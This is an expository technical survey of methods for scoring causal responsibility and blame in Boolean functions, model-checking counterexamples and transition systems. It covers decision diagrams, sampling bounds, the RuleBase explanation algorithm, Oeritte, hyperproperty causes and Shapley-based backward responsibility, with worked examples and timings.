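Solving a separate search problem for each of 2ⁿ assignments would be hopeless. Harder and colleagues instead compute, for each k, the set of all assignments in which an input becomes critical after at most k flips. Let G(k) be the fraction of assignments in this set. Then

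blame = G(0) + Σ (G(k) − G(k−1)) / (k+1),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. Each difference is the fraction of assignments whose smallest critical set has exactly k members.

The sets can be computed recursively. An input becomes critical after at most k flips if k − 1 flips are enough, or if flipping some other input leads to an assignment from which k − 1 more are enough. This recursion gives modified blame. For ordinary blame, the program must also store the original outcome, because the flips have to preserve it.

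For channel A in the plant, G(0) is 1/2, since the channel is critical whenever the bypass is off. One flip is enough in the two assignments where the bypass is on and the channels disagree, so G(1) is 3/4. The last two assignments need two flips, so G(2) is 1. Blame is therefore 1/2 + (1/4)/2 + (1/4)/3 = 17/24, as before.

The program stores each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that tests the inputs in a fixed order and merges identical parts. Counting assignments is quick once the diagram exists. As k increases, the diagrams grow at first, then shrink because more and more assignments belong to the set, and the diagram is trivial once the set contains them all.

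An alternative is *projected model counting*, which uses the flip variables from the SAT encoding but doesn't fix the run. The counter counts the settings of the original inputs for which at least one choice of flips works, and it counts each setting only once. The formula stays fairly short, but this method was much slower in the experiments.

Decision diagrams also suit the dominating mapping, where a coalition succeeds if it can force a violation whatever the other inputs are. The recursion removes one input at a time:

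- If the coalition controls the input, it succeeds if it can force a violation with the input at 1 or with the input at 0.
- If it doesn't, it must force a violation in both cases with the same settings, so the program combines the two functions with AND and continues.

In the plant, a coalition with the bypass always succeeds, because f is 1 whenever x is 1. Without the bypass, the remaining function is y XOR z, and only a coalition with both channels can force it to 1. The bypass's Banzhaf value is the fraction of successful coalitions among those that include it minus the fraction among those that don't, which is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

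### Timings on circuits

Harder and colleagues timed these methods on formulas generated from the ISCAS'99 benchmark circuits, with a one-hour limit on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Blame and the dominating mapping both start from a finished decision diagram, so their times don't include building it.

| Circuit | Variables | Influence (clause form) | Influence (any formula) | Building the diagram | Dominating mapping | Blame |
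|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b02 | 26 | 0.005 s | 0.05 s | 0.001 s | 0.002 s | 3.6 s |
| b06 | 44 | 0.007 s | 0.10 s | 0.003 s | 0.006 s | 11.6 min |
| b01 | 45 | 0.007 s | 0.11 s | 0.004 s | 0.008 s | 51 min |
| b03 | 156 | 0.011 s | 0.44 s | 54 s | 1.8 s | over 1 hour |
| b10 | 201 | 0.027 s | 0.66 s | 19 s | 3.2 s | over 1 hour |
| b13 | 352 | 0.034 s | 1.1 s | over 1 hour | – | – |
| b12 | 1,072 | 0.23 s | 8.6 s | over 1 hour | – | – |

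Projected model counting failed to compute blame within the hour even for the 26-variable circuit.

Each time is for one variable. If the others take about as long, ranking all 1,072 variables of the largest circuit by influence takes about four minutes, while ranking the 45 variables of b01 by blame takes more than a day and a half. Blame is therefore practical for a model with a few dozen inputs, such as a fault tree for one subsystem, and influence for models with a thousand or more. The dominating mapping takes little computation whenever the diagram fits in memory. Running time doesn't depend only on the number of variables, since b01 has one more than b06 but took more than four times as long.

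### The clause-form trap

The two influence columns differ because of how the program receives the function. Most solvers and model counters require *clause form*, an AND of clauses, each an OR of inputs or their negations. The standard conversion is the Tseytin translation, which adds a helper variable for each part of the formula. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, but the influences can change.

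Harder and colleagues give the example x OR (NOT x AND y). This is the same function as x OR y, so both inputs have an influence of 1/2. The translation adds a helper t and requires that t equal (NOT x AND y) and that x OR t be true. If we treat t as a third input, x has an influence of 3/4 and y only 1/4, and we would get no error message.

The translation changes the influences because it makes t depend on x and y. Each setting of x and y allows only one value of t, so both formulas have three satisfying assignments. But computing the influence of x means flipping x while keeping every other variable fixed, including t. After the flip, t may no longer have the value that its definition requires, and the new formula is then false whatever the value of the original function.

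Flipping x before translating the formula into clauses avoids the trap. The formula to translate is "f with x = 1, XOR f with x = 0", which is true exactly when x is critical. The helpers don't affect the number of solutions, because each setting of the real inputs still determines their values. Dividing that number by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of settings of the other inputs, gives the influence. For the plant's bypass, the formula reduces to "the channels agree", which holds in two of four settings. This method took 8.6 seconds on the largest circuit. The 0.23-second method is correct only if the clauses describe the intended function without helpers.

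### Faster methods for monotone functions

A monotone function's influences are Banzhaf values, so newer tools from database research can also compute them. *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (2023) splits a function into parts that share no inputs or can't be true together, then combines their values. The algorithm can also stop early and return an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) computes the values from a more compact kind of circuit, in time proportional to the circuit's size times the number of inputs. Converting the function into such a circuit is the computationally demanding step.

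*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) computes the values of all inputs in linear time for formulas in a special weighted form, which lets it score each term separately and add the results. The same paper proves that computing Banzhaf values is #P-hard for formulas in ordinary clause form.

These tools would give a misleading result for the plant. They define an input's contribution as the change in f when the input switches from 0 to 1, with the coalition's other members at 1 and all other inputs at 0. With the bypass off, switching channel A from 0 to 1 causes a violation if channel B reads 0 and removes one if channel B reads 1. The two contributions cancel, so channel A gets a Banzhaf value of 0 although its influence is 1/2.

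### Sampling influence

Sampling avoids both the counting and the translation. Draw an assignment at random, evaluate f, flip the input and evaluate f again. The fraction of draws in which the outcome changes is an estimate of the influence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of draws m needed for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

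m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, m is about 18,400. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the plant and a circuit with a million inputs need the same number of draws. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Guaranteeing the 0.01 error for all 1,072 variables of the largest circuit at once requires replacing δ with δ/1,072, which raises m to about 53,300. The same draws can be used for every variable.

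Sampling only requires running the system, so it works without a formula. It also works with realistic probabilities, including those under which sensors normally agree, as long as the analyst can draw situations from the right distribution.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If any one of 20 inputs is enough to cause a violation, each has an influence of about 0.000002, and 18,400 draws will probably produce an estimate of 0. That estimate is within the guaranteed error but useless for comparing the inputs. Averages over failures have a similar problem. With the earlier realistic probabilities, the plant fails in 10.9% of situations, so collecting 18,400 failures takes about 169,000 draws. For a system that fails once in a million situations, collecting that many takes about 18 billion draws.

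### Why sampling blame is harder

Drawing situations is just as easy for blame, but scoring each one requires finding its smallest critical set. Finding a critical set of size 5 shows that the score is at least 1/6, but a smaller set may exist and would make the score higher. Random search therefore tends to underestimate responsibility, and drawing more situations doesn't remove the error. The search can also fail to find any critical set. If one of 100 inputs has a single critical set of five members, a random choice of five other inputs has about a 1 in 72 million chance of finding it.

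Elimelech and colleagues also consider exact responsibility intractable in practice, and they approximate it step by step through random sampling. If a formula for f is available, a better approach is to sample only the situations and use a SAT solver to find the smallest critical set in each. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies and about 18,400 situations are again enough. At a tenth of a second per situation, this would take about half an hour.

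An analyst can save time by ignoring critical sets with more than K members, but must allow for the omitted scores. With the usual share function, each omitted score is at most 1/(K+2), so stopping at K = 2 can lower the average by up to 1/4. With the share function 1/2ᵏ, each omitted score is at most 1/2ᴷ⁺¹, so stopping at K = 6 lowers the average by less than 0.01. The usual function would need K = 99 for the same guarantee.

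## Finding responsible events in a model checker's counterexample

A counterexample is a table with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. An analyst can change the values in its cells and check the specification again, so the definitions for a single failing run apply almost unchanged. However, the table can have thousands of cells, and one specification may refer to several time steps.

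### Turning a run into an assignment

Engineers often write specifications in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to AND, OR and NOT. Four of them are enough here:

- *always p*: p holds now and at every later step.
- *eventually p*: p holds now or at some later step.
- *next p*: p holds at the following step.
- *p until q*: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

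"Every request eventually receives a grant" becomes "always (if request, then eventually grant)".

A run of n steps over v variables assigns values to n × v inputs, each of which is one variable at one step. The violation function f is 1 if this assignment violates the formula. For an infinite run, the model checker gives a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

Treating the cells as independent inputs ignores how one signal in the design may determine another a step later, so a table with one changed cell may describe a run that the design can't produce. Scores for the cells show how the run violates the formula, but not why the design produced that run.

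### Responsibility for a satisfied specification

Chockler and colleagues applied the degree of responsibility to specifications that hold. If a run satisfies "eventually p" because p is true in three states, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, like the three redundant grants described earlier.

They wanted to refine *coverage*, a check engineers can run after a successful verification. A specification covers a state if changing a chosen variable in that state would violate the specification, and such a state has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their example system contains those three grants, a single grant that follows another request, and a grant that no request needs. The specification covers only the single grant. The unneeded grant has a degree of responsibility of 0, so the degrees distinguish a backup from a state that contributes nothing, which coverage can't do.

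A coverage check concerns the whole system, because changing a state's label affects every run through that state. With a counterexample, the analyst changes one moment of one run. Baier and colleagues describe the first as a forward-looking use of the causal test and the second as a backward-looking use of the same test.

A formula's scores can also differ greatly between a run that satisfies it and one that violates it. If p is false throughout a run, "eventually p" fails and every step scores 1, because making p true at any single step would satisfy it. If p is true in three states, "never p" fails and each of those states again scores 1/3. "Never p" is the negation of "eventually p", so each state has the same critical sets for both formulas.

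### Marking the causes of the first failure

*Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) presents the method behind the red dots in RuleBase. The method needs only the trace and the failed formula, so it works with any model checker and with simulation traces.

Their definition of a cause differs from the general one partly because it considers only the first failure, which they found the most interesting to users. If p is false at steps 2 and 3, the value of p at step 2 is the only cause of the failure of "always p".

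The definition also restricts the contingency to values whose change could help satisfy the formula. A variable with value 0 qualifies if it occurs in the formula without a negation, and a variable with value 1 qualifies if it occurs under a negation. The condition of an "if" counts as negated. A cell is a cause if the analyst can change some set of qualifying cells so that the failure remains and the cell is then critical.

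When each variable occurs only with a negation or only without one, this restriction means that every allowed change can only help satisfy the specification. If the violation persists after all the changes in a set, it also persists after any subset of them, which is the extra condition in the updated definition of a cause. The causes are therefore the same as under the updated definition.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, and the user of an interactive tool is waiting for the answer. RuleBase therefore uses an approximation that takes time proportional to the size of the formula and the length of the trace. It works through the formula recursively:

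- If a variable or its negation fails at a step, mark that cell.
- If an AND fails, mark the causes of every part that fails.
- If an OR fails, both parts have failed, so mark the causes of both.
- If "next p" fails, mark the causes of p's failure at the following step.
- If "always p" fails, go to the first step at which p fails and mark the causes there.

"Until" has a similar rule. If the trace ends in a loop, the algorithm first writes out enough repetitions of the loop.

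### One trace by hand

Take the specification "always (if request, then next (grant AND valid))" and this run:

| Signal | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| valid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm first rewrites the condition as "NOT request, OR next (grant AND valid)". It then proceeds as follows:

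1. At step 0 there is no request, so the condition holds.
2. At step 1 there is a request, so "NOT request" fails. Mark the request at step 1.
3. The other part of the OR also fails, because grant and valid are both 0 at step 2. Mark both.
4. This is the first failure, so stop.

The result is three red dots among 15 cells. They look alike, but their degrees of responsibility differ. Removing the request repairs the first failure at once, whereas turning on the grant helps only if valid is also on. The scores change again if f covers the whole run, where the request at step 3 also goes unanswered:

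| Cell | Score for the first failure | Score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| request at step 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| grant at step 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| valid at step 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| request at step 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| grant at step 4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The restriction on contingencies changes the result even in this small run. Under the original definition of a cause, the missing grant at step 1 would have responsibility 1/4 for the first failure, because it would become critical after three changes: adding a request at step 0, turning on valid at step 1 and removing the real request. Beer and colleagues exclude this contingency because adding a request can't help to satisfy the specification.

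### Where the approximation goes wrong

Beer and colleagues call the algorithm's output an over-approximation, meaning it may include cells that are not causes. For example, if p and q are both 0 in the formula "p AND (p OR q)", both parts of the AND fail and the algorithm marks both variables. But the formula is equivalent to p alone, so q can never be a cause.

The algorithm can also omit causes when a variable occurs both with and without a negation, as the plant's channel readings do. In the run (1,0,0), both readings are causes under Beer and colleagues' definition and under the original one. The algorithm finds that the part of the formula about the channels holds and marks only the bypass, a result that matches the updated definition.

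Beer and colleagues report that the algorithm produced the exact set of causes for practical examples. Even when the set is exact, the dots don't show which cells have to change together.

### Minimal repairs and sufficient reasons

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) supplies this missing information with two kinds of explanation. A *contrastive explanation*, or minimal repair, is a minimal set of cells that could be changed to satisfy the specification. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of cells whose values guarantee the violation whatever the other cells contain.

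The run above has four minimal repairs. Each combines a repair of the first failure (remove the request at step 1, or turn on both grant and valid at step 2) with a repair of the second (remove the request at step 3, or turn on the grant at step 4). It has three sufficient reasons:

- a request at step 1 and no grant at step 2
- a request at step 1 and no valid signal at step 2
- a request at step 3 and no grant at step 4

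Every repair has to change at least one cell in every sufficient reason, since otherwise the violation would still be guaranteed. Fionda and colleagues prove that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a cell with every repair, and that the same holds with repairs and sufficient reasons swapped. They also prove that, for runs of fixed length, the minimal repairs are the causes under Meng and Alrajeh's 2025 definition, which extends the approach of Beer and colleagues from single cells to combinations.

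The repairs also give the scores directly. Under the updated definition, a cell's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair that contains it. This follows in two steps:

1. Remove the cell from such a repair. No selection of the remaining cells removes the violation, because the repair was minimal, so they form a critical set that passes the updated check.
2. Conversely, add the cell to its smallest valid critical set. The result removes the violation. No smaller selection does, because it would either fail the updated check or give a smaller critical set.

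In the example, the missing grant at step 2 occurs only in repairs with three cells, so it scores 1/3. The engineer can therefore read the scores directly from a tool's list of minimal repairs, and can also see which changes belong together. Fionda and colleagues implemented the search for both kinds of explanation with a logic-programming solver and tested it on real event logs.

### Following the failure into the design

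All these methods mark only variables that occur in the formula, although the fault is often elsewhere in the design. Oeritte, a tool for the control logic of plants such as nuclear power stations, also searches the rest of the design. Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Visual counterexample explanation for model checking with OERITTE*, note that industrial traces can have tens of steps with dozens of variables each. Oeritte first marks the relevant values in the formula, using an extension of the algorithm of Beer and colleagues. The analyst then clicks on one of these values in a diagram of the design, and Oeritte traces it back through the connected blocks. For example, if an AND block outputs 0, the tool follows the inputs that are 0. At a delay block, it goes back one step in the trace.

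The test case was a real design fault from the nuclear industry. An operator can select mode A or mode B, and a signal c switches the system from A to B automatically. The specification forbids both modes from being active for two consecutive cycles, but in the counterexample both were active at steps 2 and 3. Tracing mode B back from step 3 highlighted almost the whole diagram, but the analyst noticed that the memory block for mode B had switched on at step 1 and never reset. Two more clicks showed that c blocked the reset at step 2 and that the operator's command for mode A had already ended by step 3. The fault thus required a very short command that arrived one cycle before c switched off.

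The causes Oeritte reports are sufficient to produce a value, but changing them does not always change that value. In one of the paper's examples, a block computes "u AND NOT u", which is always 0. Oeritte reports u as the cause even though u has no effect on the output and would have a degree of responsibility of 0.

The crowded highlighting led to a second version. In *Change-based causes in counterexample explanation for model checking*, Ovsiannikova, Pakonen and Vyatkin (2021) start from 1,079 properties that the Finnish research centre VTT collected during two years of nuclear projects. Of these, 92% have the form "always (if p, then q)". Such a property usually fails because p becomes true while q stays false. At each block, the new version therefore follows only the inputs that have just changed. If none have, it follows all the relevant inputs, as before.

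One of its two case studies concerns a controller that must never be enabled with a set point of zero. A measurement fault at step 0 made a block output its default value, zero. When the control mode came on at step 1, the memory stored that zero as the set point and the controller started. The explanation graph showed that the same event had both enabled the controller and frozen the wrong value.

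All three case studies revisit faults that earlier work had described. They are good evidence that the highlighted paths lead to real faults, but they don't measure whether engineers who don't know the fault would find it faster with the paths highlighted. Measuring that would require a controlled trial with users.

### Specifications that compare several runs

Some security requirements can't be checked on one run. *Observational determinism*, for instance, requires that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, so that an observer learns nothing about secret inputs. A counterexample to this requirement is a pair of runs. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) extends the modified definition of a cause to such sets of runs.

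In their example, the first run has no secret input, and its public output is on at steps 1 and 2. The second run has a secret input at steps 0 and 1, and its public output is off at step 1 and on at step 2. The outputs differ at step 1, so secret information leaks. Removing the secret input at step 0 makes the outputs agree at step 1. But the secret input at step 1, which had no effect before, now turns the public output off at step 2, so the runs still differ.

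The second secret input is like Billy's throw in the rock-throwing problem. Holding the public output at step 2 at its actual value of "on" makes the runs agree, so the first secret input is a cause by itself. Without this contingency, both secret inputs would appear to be necessary parts of the cause. The run with the output held fixed is impossible in the original system, so Coenen and colleagues construct an extended model in which an analyst can override outputs.

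Their program first uses a solver to find candidate inputs, then tests combinations of them, starting with the smallest. On six examples, it found all minimal causes in 0.06 to 1.5 seconds. An earlier tool, HyperVis, highlighted only values that occur in the formula, so in the example above it marked the differing public outputs and missed the secret input.

Real-time specifications, which limit how much time may pass between events, need a further extension. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) defines causes for violations of these specifications in models with clocks.

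### Causes that are themselves temporal formulas

A set of marked cells doesn't show whether two events caused a failure together or separately, or whether an event inside a loop mattered once or had to recur forever. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) addresses part of this problem by describing causes through the order of events. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024), Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues go further and compute a cause that is itself a temporal property, which can also specify exact steps.

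The method compares the actual run with others. Run A is at least as close to the actual run as run B if every input changed in A is also changed in B. Run B belongs to the cause if B and every such run A show the effect, which here is the violation.

The plant's run (1,1,0) gives a simple illustration. Its minimal repairs are to change x and y, or to change x and z. The cause therefore contains the runs in which neither of these pairs has changed completely, which is the property

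x OR (y AND NOT z).

In words, the cause is that the bypass was on, or channel A read 1 while channel B read 0. The opposite disagreement, with the bypass off, also violates the specification, but it isn't part of the cause because it is further from the actual run than two runs that satisfy the specification. The three inputs each score 1/2, so only the formula shows that the bypass alone, or the two readings together, would have been enough.

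Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called CORP and tested it on *arbiters*, which share a resource among several clients. When an unfair arbiter never granted client 0's requests, CORP identified the cause as the client with priority always requesting. For an arbiter that gives grants in turn regardless of requests, CORP returned "true" as the cause of a grant, because every run contains a grant.

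In another test, a neural network had designed a faulty circuit. A combination of four input values over the first three steps caused the violation. Changing any one of them removes the violation, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Most of the arbiter problems took a fraction of a second. The hardest, with four clients and 46 states, took 33 seconds. The tool expressed its cause as an automaton with 214 states, though a person can write it as "client 0 requests infinitely often". The researchers had to work out short formulas like this one by hand, so most engineers couldn't yet read the tool's output as an explanation.

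### Comparing with the most similar passing run

An alternative is to look for a run that satisfies the specification and differs as little as possible from the failing one. The differences serve as the explanation. If the analyst may change any cell and measures difference by the number of changed cells, this method finds exactly the cells with the highest degree of responsibility, which is 1/t, where t is the smallest number of changes needed.

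The hand-worked trace shows how this comparison can disagree with the red dots. Making the whole run pass takes two changes. The most similar passing runs remove the request at step 1 and either remove the request at step 3 or turn on the grant at step 4. None of them changes grant or valid at step 2, although both have red dots. An engineer would probably want to repair the missing grant, but the comparison leads to removing the request. Properties of the form "if p, then q" are prone to this problem because making p false always satisfies them, and they are the most common kind in VTT's collection.

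In *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) use distances differently. They consider only runs that the system can produce. A set of states C caused a run to reach a failure if the most similar runs that avoid C also avoid the failure. In one of their examples, a driver takes exit B from a highway, goes straight through a town and gets stuck in a traffic jam on access road B. If she had taken exit A or C and otherwise driven the same way, she would have reached a different access road. Taking exit B is therefore a cause, even though some routes from the other exits also lead to the jam.

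For the plant, this test and the degree of responsibility can also give conflicting results. For the run (1,1,0), the most similar run with the bypass off still has disagreeing channels and still fails, so "bypass on" is not a cause by itself, although its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The but-for test fails in this run for the same reason.

The verdict also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Parreaux and colleagues describe a system in which the failing run passes through a state C and produces the labels a, b, c, d. Two other runs avoid C:

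| Run | Labels | Reaches the failure? | Labels that differ | First state that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing run | a, b, c, d | yes | – | – |
| Alternative 1 | a, b, c, d | no | 0 | second |
| Alternative 2 | a, b, a, d | yes | 1 | second |

If similarity means the number of matching labels, alternative 1 is the closest run and avoids the failure, so C is a cause. If similarity means how long two runs pass through the same states, both alternatives are equally close and one of them still fails, so C is not a cause.

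Parreaux and colleagues prove that a computer can check a proposed cause in polynomial time under either measure, and also under a third, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's labels into the other's. They suggest counting matching labels for systems that move through fixed stages, and insertions and deletions for runs in which the labels are actions. They leave it to future experiments to determine which measure gives the most sensible causes in which situations. Until then, engineers using such a tool should know which measure it uses.

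## Dividing responsibility among states and components

Scores for the cells of a trace show how a run violates its specification, but the fault usually lies in a decision somewhere in the system. A *transition system* represents such decisions with a finite set of states, a starting state, and arrows that show which states can follow which. When several arrows leave a state, the system can take any of them. An operator, a scheduler or an unreliable network may determine the choice. A state's score measures how much the failure depended on the choice at that state.

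*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a score for *safety* specifications, which forbid the system from reaching a bad state. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* extended it to other specifications in 2025, and a longer version followed in 2026.

### Engraving the failing run

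The method starts from a run that violated the specification. For each coalition of states, it asks whether different choices at those states could have secured the specification:

1. Keep all the arrows at the coalition's states.
2. At every other state on the run, delete all arrows except the one the run followed. This *engraves* the run in the system, so the same run happens again unless the coalition changes it.
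3. Let one player make the choices at the coalition's states and try to satisfy the specification.
4. Decide who makes the choices at states the run never visited. Under the *pessimistic* assumption, an opponent makes them and tries to cause a violation. Under the *optimistic* assumption, the coalition's player makes them too.
5. The coalition succeeds if its player can win whatever the opponent does.

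A state's *backward responsibility* is its Shapley value in this game. The states' values add up to 1 if at least one run satisfies the specification.

A coalition can use only transitions that the system already has, so every alternative run is one that the modelled system can produce. An analyst who flips individual values in a trace is not restricted in this way.

### Three railway switches by hand

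The 2024 paper's main example is a small railway network. Switch 1 sends a train to switch 2 or switch 3, and each of those sends it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line. In the failing run, the train went from switch 1 to switch 2 and then onto the unfinished line.

| Coalition | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails | fails |
| switch 1 | fails | succeeds |
| switch 2 | succeeds | succeeds |
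| switch 3 | fails | fails |
| any two, or all three | succeeds | succeeds |

Switch 2 succeeds alone because it can send the train to its destination. Switch 3 fails alone because the engraved run never reaches it. The two assumptions give different results only for switch 1, which can divert the train to switch 3. Nobody observed what switch 3 would have done. Under the pessimistic assumption it sends the train onto the unfinished line, while under the optimistic one it helps the train reach its destination.

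The Shapley weights are the same as for the plant's three inputs. Under the pessimistic assumption, switch 2 changes the outcome when added to the empty coalition, to switch 1 or to switch 3, so it scores 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Switch 1 changes the outcome only when added to switch 3, and switch 3 only when added to switch 1, so each scores 1/6. These are also the plant's Shapley values for forcing a violation, because there too one input was enough by itself and the other two were enough together.

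Under the optimistic assumption, switches 1 and 2 each succeed alone. Adding either one to the empty coalition or to switch 3 turns failure into success, so each scores 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Switch 3 scores 0.

### States that the run never visited

Switch 3 had to score 0 under the optimistic assumption, because only states on the run can have a positive optimistic score. The proof compares the game before and after a state t that is not on the run joins a coalition C:

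1. Engraving deletes arrows only at states on the run. Adding t to C therefore leaves the engraved system unchanged.
2. The coalition's player already makes the choice at t, because the run never visited it. Adding t to C therefore gives the player no new choices.
3. The two games are identical, so t contributes nothing to C. This holds for every C, so t scores 0.

For safety specifications, all states with a positive optimistic score have the same score. If a coalition can avoid the bad state, take the coalition state on its new route that lies furthest along the original run. That state could have avoided the bad state alone. From there, the new route either never rejoins the original run or rejoins it at or before that state. If it rejoins, the original run leads back to the same state, which can turn off again. The route can't rejoin further along, because no later coalition state would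 stop it from reaching the bad state. If w states can succeed alone, each therefore scores 1/w.

The optimistic score is thus a yes-or-no test, which is sometimes enough. Baier and colleagues apply it to a lost twelve-move game of peg solitaire, in which a player removes pegs by jumping over them and tries to leave only one. The last position with a positive score was the one before the eighth move, so that move made a win impossible.

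A ranking requires the pessimistic score. In a model of Dresden Central Station, a train arrived at the wrong platform. One switch could have corrected the train's route alone and scores 3/4. Three others would all have had to change together to correct it, and each scores 1/12. Four more switches lie on another route to the right platform but score 0, because that route also passes through the first switch, which could have corrected the train's route without them.

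The pessimistic score can also give responsibility to someone who did nothing. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) describes a window fitter, Rebeca, who installs ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass. Ada then breaks the window with a rock. Rebeca scores 2/3 and Ada scores 1/6. Julia, who threw nothing, also scores 1/6, because she might have thrown a rock if Ada hadn't. These scores are a reasonable measure of who could have guaranteed an intact window, but they would be a poor account of who broke it.

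### Forward responsibility

A designer who has no failing run can leave out the engraving. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) lets an opponent control every state outside the coalition and again takes the Shapley value. This *forward responsibility* takes all possible runs into account. In the railway, any two switches can guarantee a safe arrival and no single switch can, so each scores 1/3. Engraving the failing run doubles switch 2's score, because the train reached that switch during the run.

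Forward responsibility has no optimistic version because the choice of coalition would make no difference if every state outside it cooperated. In their survey of explanations for verification, Baier and colleagues associate forward scores with designing a system and backward scores with inspecting it after a failure.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* gives an example of planning with a forward score. Ada and Rebeca leave Malmö by car at 8:00 and want to reach Västerås by 20:00. Ada drives but doesn't know the country, while Rebeca knows the way but is very tired. Rebeca scores each hour of the journey, and only 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 have positive responsibility, so she can sleep through the other hours. She must be awake at 13:00 because one route reaches Stockholm then, and a wrong turn there leads to the far north.

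Forward responsibility is an unbiased value, because one side can always force a win in these games. A coalition therefore fails to secure the specification exactly when the remaining states can force a violation, and the pairing argument given earlier for the rectifying mapping applies. Backward responsibility lacks this symmetry, because a run that violates a specification isn't a counterexample to its negation.

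### The smallest set or an average over all sets

The degree of responsibility also applies to states. A state has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the size of the smallest coalition whose outcome changes when the state joins it. Under the pessimistic assumption, switch 2 has degree 1 and the other two switches have degree 1/2 each.

The earlier objection to the score was that one coalition of size 3 outweighs hundreds of size 4. The score can also fail to distinguish an indispensable state from replaceable ones, as an example from Mascle and colleagues shows. A system sends test requests to a server and has a backup server. The specification requires it to keep testing forever and to receive only finitely many wrong answers. To guarantee this, a coalition needs the state "ok", where the system decides whether to test again, and any two of three others: the state that starts a test and the two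 servers. Every smallest successful coalition has three members, so all four states score 1/3. The Shapley value does distinguish them, giving 1/2 to "ok" and 1/6 to each of the others.

The difference between the smallest-set score and the Shapley value can be larger. Suppose components a, p and q could together have averted a failure, and component b could have done so with any three of twelve other components. The smallest-set score is higher for a (1/3) than for b (1/4), even though b belongs to 220 minimal coalitions and a to one. The Shapley value is higher for b (0.52) than for a (0.09).

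Still, belonging to many coalitions doesn't guarantee a higher Shapley value, although *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* implies that it does. Suppose b instead needed two particular partners, u and v, and any one of 300 others. It would then belong to 300 minimal coalitions of four, but its Shapley value would be very slightly lower than a's, and both would be close to 1/6. At least one of the 300 is nearly always available, so b depends on u and v much as a depends on p and q.

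An engineer repairing the system has a good reason to prefer the smallest set. She will make only one repair, and in both examples that repair changes three components if it includes a and four if it includes b. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge this advantage when they write that a high degree of responsibility points to small changes with a crucial effect.

The Shapley value also doesn't show how many changes a repair needs, because the scores always add up to 1. Two components get 1/2 each whether changing either one would have been enough or both changes were needed, as with the divided scores for the lightning and the match.

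A repairer can use the smallest-set score to find the fewest components that must change in total if a given component is part of the repair. The Shapley value measures a component's power, defined as the probability that it is the one that secures the specification when components come under control in a random order. This is useful to a designer deciding which components most deserve protection. A program that goes through every coalition to compute the Shapley value also finds the smallest one, so it can report both scores with little extra computation.

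### How hard the scores are to compute

The difficulty depends on the kind of specification. A *reachability* specification requires the system to eventually reach a goal state. A *Büchi* specification requires it to visit good states infinitely often. A *parity* specification gives each state a number and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. For each kind, the table covers both deciding whether a state's score is above 0 and computing the score.

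| Specification | Optimistic: above 0? | Optimistic: exact score | Pessimistic or forward: above 0? | Pessimistic or forward: exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Reachability | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Büchi | polynomial time | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity | in NP | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

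The entries with "in" are upper bounds, so faster algorithms may exist. The difficulty in the hard cases is that the number of coalitions doubles with each additional state. Solving the game for one coalition is usually fast, and for safety it takes time proportional to the number of states and arrows. But Mascle and colleagues note that solving even one game can take doubly exponential time when the specification is written directly in linear temporal logic.

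The polynomial-time test for Büchi specifications was the least obvious result. The test has to consider coalitions of states, because two states may succeed together when neither succeeds alone. Under the optimistic assumption, every minimal successful coalition with more than one member works the same way. One member leaves the run, passes through a good state and rejoins the run further along. The others jump back to earlier points on the run until the system reaches the first member again, and the loop repeats forever.

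To test a state on the run, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Check whether the state succeeds alone. If it does, its score is positive.
2. Otherwise, suppose that it is the member that passes through a good state. For each possible end of the loop, gather the states that could help but could not take over this role, and check whether they succeed together with the tested state.
3. If that fails, suppose that it is one of the members that jump back. For each possible loop, and each point that only the tested state may jump over, gather the other states in the same way and check again.

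If a coalition succeeds in step 2 or 3, the tested state is essential to it, because no other member can do its part. The number of combinations to try is only polynomial. The exact score is harder to compute because it requires counting coalitions, and a loop that needs one state from each of n pairs has 2ⁿ minimal coalitions. The test doesn't work for parity specifications, where a coalition may have to jump forward a second time to avoid a state with a harmful number.

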